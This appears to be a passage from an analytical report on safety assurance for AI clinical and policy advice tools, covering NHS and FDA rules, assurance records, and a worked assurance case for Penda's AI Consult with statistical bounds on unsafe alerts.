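England's National Health Service (NHS) already uses the assurance method that engineers developed for hazardous industries. It does so through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that use them. Both cover software that supports clinical decisions.

Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run hazard workshops, evaluate evidence that risks have been reduced or accepted, and review the safety case report. The team records each hazard in a log and rates its severity and likelihood.

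For a tool like AI Consult, one entry might be "comment on a sudden headache does not mention a possible bleed". The manufacturer could add an instruction to the model, test it on realistic notes and record the remaining risk. A clinic would then consider its own circumstances under DCB0160, such as whether its clinicians type their notes before or after the patient leaves. This division of work suits advice because the manufacturer knows more about the text and the clinic knows more about its readers.

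The standards do not prescribe a test for language. To rate how likely the omission is, the manufacturer could run hundreds of test cases or ask a few clinicians for their opinion, and it would enter the rating in the same field of the log either way. The quality of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the safety officer and on anyone who challenges the safety case.

After release, manufacturers and users must collect and review safety concerns, and reconsider the safety case when the system changes. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, suppliers must keep a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. The log is useful for known hazards, but a missed warning that nobody reports won't be added to it.

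The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before modern language models. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI. Its consultation on revising them closed in September 2026. The standards are described as mandatory, but the law currently requires health and care bodies only to "have regard to" them. Recent legislation allows future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

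### Independent review under the US guidance

In the United States, a developer first has to establish whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates its software as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes clinical decision support software that meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient notes or clinical guidelines
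- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review the recommendation independently.

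This is a sensible way to distinguish advice from instructions. A clinician who sees "avoid this antibiotic because a penicillin allergy was recorded in March" can check the record. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not how often they check the advice or catch a mistake. Omissions are a particular problem because a clinician can't review the basis for a recommendation the software never made.

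It is also unclear what counts as the basis of a language model's recommendation. The model can cite a guideline and give a plausible reason, but that reason may not reflect how it produced the answer. A clinician can still check whether the guideline and the patient's notes support the advice, which may be enough for a simple recommendation. This check is harder when the advice depends on weighing many details in a long record.

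In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance so that it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list of options isn't necessarily safer, even though it lets the reader compare them. Radiologists followed wrong advice from GPT-4 more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave a short answer.

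If the software meets the conditions, the developer does not have to submit evidence to the FDA before release or report injuries under the device rules. If it fails any of them and no exception applies, those rules can require both. The judgment about independent review can therefore determine whether the FDA sees any evidence.

| Regime | Evidence about the text | Evidence about the reader | Later monitoring |
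|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Tests against metrics and thresholds the provider set beforehand; declared accuracy | A design that people can oversee; competent staff; real-world tests are optional | Providers analyse data from use; deployers monitor and suspend use when necessary |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Evidence that each identified hazard has an acceptable risk | The user organisation's assessment of risks in its own setting | An updated hazard log and safety case |
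| US guidance, for software outside the device rules | A description of the method, data and validation | A professional can review the basis; no set test of whether they do | None under the device rules |

Monitoring also needs a baseline. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) compared the AI Act, the UK's AI Playbook, and frameworks from the OECD and the US standards institute NIST. All four were detailed about checks before release, but three had little on recording a system's normal behaviour when it enters service. Without that record, a department may not notice that a model update has doubled the share of replies filed under one theme. Chakraborty's proposed remedy is still a concept and needs evaluation, but the need for a baseline seems clear.

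### Discretion or fixed tests

Regulators have good reasons to let organisations choose their own tests. A clinic knows which omissions could kill a patient, and a policy department knows which distinctions matter in a consultation. A rule that 95% of answers must stay the same when a question is repeated might be too strict for brainstorming and far too lax for warnings about drug allergies. Fixed tests can also go out of date quickly, and developers may train their systems to pass them. Yorke draws on research into "management-based regulation", in which organisations design their own controls and regulators examine the reasons for their choices.

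The first argument for fixed tests is that an organisation designing its own test has an interest in a good result. Yorke's experiment showed that leaving out disputed questions can raise the reported accuracy. An organisation could do this innocently, and a buyer comparing two products would not know that their scores covered different questions. Small organisations may also lack the expertise to design a good test.

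Too much discretion can make compliance harder. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, which made the burden on providers heavier than expected. Without those standards, providers had no agreed way to show that they had met their duty.

In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups on the English standards with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups supported keeping the requirements mandatory, but participants wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems and more flexibility elsewhere. They also thought current compliance checks were too weak. Participants were already involved with the standards, so their support for keeping them is unsurprising, and their criticism of enforcement is more informative.

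For advice, it seems better to standardise what organisations must report than to set one pass mark for every use. A regulator could require every organisation to report how often answers change, which cases it excluded and what happened when readers received wrong advice. The acceptable rates could then depend on the harm an error might cause. A common test and a fixed limit would still make sense for a few well-defined dangers, such as a missed drug allergy.

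### A short assurance record

Yorke proposes a short record that would show some of these choices. The entries below are invented examples for a tool that sorts consultation replies.

| What the record covers | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and why errors or varying answers matter | Drafting a report on 4,000 replies; a missed objection could change the proposal |
| Model version and configuration | A dated model version, with the full instructions |
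| Cases tested and excluded | 500 replies tested; 40 replies in Welsh excluded |
| Results, including changed answers, shared disagreements with the reference and changed conclusions | 82% matched human labels; 15% changed label between configurations; all configurations disagreed with the human label on 9%; the largest theme changed once |
| Review rule, responsible assessor and triggers for action | Low-scoring labels go to the policy lead; repeat the tests if the model changes |
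| Untested properties | Whether officials notice wrong labels |

The last row may be the most useful, because an official who sees only "82% accurate" might assume that someone has also tested the human review. The record would also help an auditor ask why the tests left out replies in Welsh.

Yorke has not tested whether such a record improves scrutiny, and presents it as a supplement to existing guidance. The record does not replace separate assessments of safety, fairness, privacy or how well reviewers catch errors. It has no pass mark, so an organisation could accurately report poor results and still use the tool. Busy staff might copy entries from one project to the next, as those responsible for the Nimrod treated its safety case as paperwork.

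Researchers could test the idea by giving officials the same AI analyses, some flawed and some sound, with either the record or a single accuracy figure. They could compare how often officials find the flaws, and how often they wrongly reject a sound analysis because the record makes its limitations more obvious.

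## An assurance case for an advice system, worked through

Penda's medical director might ask for an assurance case when deciding whether to keep AI Consult in routine use. The one below is an illustration based on the published studies, not Penda's own document. Its top claim is "In Penda's clinics, with this version of the tool, AI Consult's comments do not raise the rate of harmful decisions."

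"This version" means the second version of the tool, running on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with the instructions used in the randomised trial. A harmful decision is a diagnosis, treatment or referral that a panel of Kenyan family physicians would judge likely to harm the patient. The baseline is the same clinicians working without the tool. The case assumes that physicians can recognise a harmful decision from the notes.

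The rate of harmful decisions depends on how often the comments are wrong and on how clinicians respond to right and wrong comments, so the case needs a subclaim about each. Three more subclaims cover the limits on use, the detection of problems, and later changes.

| Subclaim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool comments only on the kinds of visit that the evidence covers, and clinicians can overrule it | The design of the software and the trial's entry rules |
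| No more than 5% of comments are unsafe or inappropriate | The panel's ratings of 1,000 red alerts |
| Clinicians act on good comments and reject bad ones | The panel's judgement of how clinicians responded to those alerts |
| Penda detects problems before they affect many patients | The "left in red" rate |
| Any change to the model, instructions or alert thresholds triggers new tests | Version control of the instructions |

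### Limits on use

Engineers can inspect the software to confirm that clinicians are free to overrule it, which gives direct evidence for the subclaim. Restrictions on access are also easy to check, though they can fail. During the trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues counted 45 protocol violations as a result. Staff soon found and corrected the error.

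The strongest defeater is that the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, but the software runs automatically, so in routine use it presumably comments on some emergencies. Penda could switch the tool off for those visits. The director could also leave emergencies out of the claim, which would make the claim accurate but wouldn't stop a clinician from reading a bad comment about a very sick child.

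### The text, and a limit of 5.4%

The panel rated 31 of the 1,000 red alerts "somewhat unsafe or inappropriate" and 11 "unsafe and inappropriate", 42 in all. This evidence is direct, because it comes from the same clinics and the same version of the tool. The observed rate of 4.2% is below the director's limit of 5%, but another 1,000 alerts might have had a higher rate.

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample would contain 42 or fewer unsafe alerts only 5% of the time:

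Σ C(1000, k) p^k (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.05, summing from k = 0 to 42

With no unsafe alerts, only the first term of this equation would remain, which is the formula for failure-free tests. Solving the equation numerically gives p = 0.054, or about 5.4%. This is just above the 5% limit, so the subclaim fails even for red alerts. If the observed rate stayed at 4.2%, the panel would need to review about twice as many alerts to bring the bound down to 5%.

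The calculation treats the alerts as independent and randomly sampled. Alerts to the same clinician may be alike, which would raise the bound. The trial's planners used a multiplier of 1.5 for this kind of similarity. With that multiplier, 1,000 alerts count as about 667 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5.7%.

The strongest defeater is that the bound holds only for red alerts. The panel's figure does not cover yellow comments, or green ticks that should have been warnings, and reviewing more red alerts would not extend it to either.

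The first version of the tool shows how much the result also depends on the measure. In the safety review of that version, Agweyu and colleagues report that 1,455 of 1,469 responses at least mostly followed local guidelines, but 115 contained harmful recommendations. Since only 14 responses did not at least mostly follow the guidelines, at least 101 of the harmful ones did. A case that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful responses.

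The choice of reviewers may matter just as much. Penda's quality team had found none of 99 responses from the first version unsafe. If 7.8% of those responses had been harmful, as in the later review, the chance of finding none would have been 0.922^99, or about 1 in 3,000. The later review covered only the longest type of response, which may explain part of the difference, but the two groups of reviewers probably also applied different standards. The claim should therefore name the reviewers as well as the limit.

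### What clinicians did with the comments

The panel judged that only 28.4% of clinicians' responses to red alerts were justified. This finding is direct evidence against the subclaim and its strongest defeater.

The trial also compared clinicians with and without the tool, which is closer to the top claim than any single subclaim. Reviewers found the treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool, and this is the best evidence for the tool. However, the software let clinicians copy parts of a comment into the notes, so the reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's text. Penda could check this by comparing the written plans with what its on-site pharmacies dispensed.

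The plans could also be better on average and still include a few dangerous ones. In the trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The 95% confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds with the tool to 94% higher, so there were too few of these events to show whether the tool makes them more or less likely.

### Detecting problems and changes

The "left in red" rate is direct evidence that Penda can detect unresolved red alerts. The strongest defeater is that the model misses errors. Physicians found missed errors in a third of the visits whose last treatment response was green.

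Some problems are found only by watching people use the tool. Korom and colleagues report that responses slowed during the rollout because more requests were arriving at once. Testing before release had missed this problem, but Penda discovered it by shadowing clinicians and then cut the average response time to under three seconds. The trial also had an independent safety board, which reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the tool. In routine use, the director would have to assign that job to someone else.

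The evidence about changes is indirect. Version control lets Penda see when its own instructions change, but it doesn't test the effects of those changes. The strongest defeater is that the model may have changed during the trial. Penda also designed the tool so that it could easily switch to another model, which is useful but makes a rule about retesting more important. The director can make it a rule that the case lapses after any change until Penda has repeated the affected tests.

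### The missing subclaim

Even if all five subclaims were true, the top claim would not follow, because clinicians who have come to rely on alerts may think less carefully when none appears. The case needs a sixth subclaim, that when the tool raises no alert, clinicians decide at least as well as they did before they had it. This subclaim is easy to overlook because people focus on the parts that work, as they did when they missed the infusion pump's subclaim about hearing the alarm.

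During the quality study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians improved their own practice. It could also mean that clinicians learned what to type to avoid an alert. In the trial report, Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. Penda could learn more by withdrawing the tool from some clinicians for a few weeks and reviewing their decisions.

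### What the evidence does support

| Subclaim | Result | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Survives with an exclusion | It holds outside emergencies |
| Text | Narrowed | At most about 5.4% of red alerts are unsafe or inappropriate |
| Clinicians' response | Replaced | Clinicians with the tool record appropriate treatment plans more often |
| Detection | Narrowed | Penda can detect unresolved red alerts |
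| Changes | Becomes a condition | The case lapses after a change until Penda repeats the tests |
| Decisions without an alert | Unsupported | Missed warnings and loss of skill remain as doubts |

Nobody has shown that the risk from missed warnings is small, so the director can't accept the original top claim and simply list them as a residual doubt. The claim itself has to become weaker:

"In non-emergency visits to Penda's clinics during the trial, clinicians with AI Consult recorded appropriate treatment plans more often than those without it. At most about 5.4% of the tool's red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, and the odds of treatment failure within 14 days were at most 8% higher with it."

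The 8% is the upper end of the trial's adjusted confidence interval. It should reassure the director somewhat, but nobody had set 8% as the acceptable limit before seeing the results. Agweyu and colleagues caution that finding no difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe.

This claim seems strong enough to justify keeping the tool while physicians review a random sample of yellow comments and green ticks. It would not justify telling clinicians they can rely on a green tick, or removing other checks because the tool is there.

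### What York's BIG argument would add

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader structure that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the people and organisation around the AI. A grounded case builds on established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

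The structure has four linked arguments, covering ethics, the whole system, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model. The third would barely apply here, because Penda gives instructions to a general-purpose model instead of training its own. The fourth would require evidence about GPT-4o itself, such as independent audits and attempts to make it misbehave. That evidence would fill a gap in the worked case, though general tests of a model would be weak evidence about its comments on a feverish child in Nairobi.

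The ethics argument would make a bigger difference. Penda ranked clinicians by their "left in red" rates, which encouraged them to act on good alerts but could also pressure them to follow the few unsafe ones. Habli and colleagues warn that oversight suffers when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI. The worked case treats the ranking as background, but under the BIG argument Penda would have to justify it, preferably after asking clinicians whether they feel free to leave an alert red.

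Under the BIG argument, Penda would also need to trace each clinical hazard to the model's behaviour. For example, the first version sometimes flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which reviewers considered a misreading at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Penda could link the hazard of needless treatment to an instruction about altitude, and link that instruction to a set of test notes.

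### What safety engineers would change

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases researchers have proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They object that these researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety.

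The worked case has the same weakness, since most of its evidence comes from studies of a finished tool. Feakins and colleagues would start with the hazards and ask whether Penda could eliminate each one. If it couldn't, Penda would reduce the hazard's likelihood or severity until further effort was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British safety engineers call this reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

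Penda's development history contains material for such an argument. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check while the clinician was still typing, which led to a run of inappropriate alerts. Engineers removed this hazard by changing the trigger. An early design also showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick ended the waiting, but clinicians may now take it as reassurance. A hazard log would list both the old risk and the new one.

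ALARP also means that meeting a 5% limit on unsafe alerts would not be enough if Penda could easily do better. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, so cost alone would be a poor reason not to test a newer model, though speed might be a better reason.

Finally, Feakins and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each remaining risk. This matters at Penda because Kenya's medical device regulator decided the product was outside its remit. The medical director would probably be responsible for the risk of missed warnings.

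Both approaches would improve the case, but Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work for regulating safety. Starting from hazards still seems right, because it would have drawn attention to missed warnings before anyone counted red alerts.

### Does the director understand the case?

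The director, like the clinicians, has to make a decision based on a text. The assurance case may be clear and well organised, and an AI may have helped write it, but neither fact shows that the director understands it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient" to make this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. For each of these, the decision-maker must demonstrate five abilities. The questions below are invented examples for the director.

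| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why doesn't the 5.4% bound apply to yellow comments? | The panel's figure comes only from red alerts |
| Explain | What would you tell a clinician about the trial? | It found no clear effect on treatment failure, and a modest benefit or a slight harm is possible |
| Predict | What happens to the case if Penda replaces GPT-4o? | The bound lapses, but tests showing that alerts reach the screen may still hold |
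| Challenge | An AI-written summary concludes that the trial proved the tool safe. What is wrong with it? | The trial was too small to rule out rare, serious harms |
| Revise | What finding would make you withdraw your approval? | A review of green visits shows that the tool often endorses dangerous treatments |

The director doesn't have to master everything. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which the decision-maker relies on someone else's understanding and records why that is justified. The director could leave the binomial calculation to a statistician, for example, but would still need to know what the result covers.

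The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The director may not know how GPT-4o produces a comment, but this matters little here because the evidence concerns the comments themselves. It is more serious if the director does not know why two groups of reviewers disagreed about the first version, because the 5.4% figure depends on reviewers' standards. The final verdict is that the director's understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

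A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, playing roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They began with a decision to deploy the agent and ended with a less critical decision to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements also forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. They devised tests of understanding but did not try them on anyone, so it is still unknown whether people who pass make better decisions.

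Barrett and colleagues also leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, such as a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. In Penda's shorter chain, the director would rely on a statistician, who would rely on the physicians' ratings of treatment plans. The problem is that the physicians relied on notes that clinicians could have partly copied from AI Consult.
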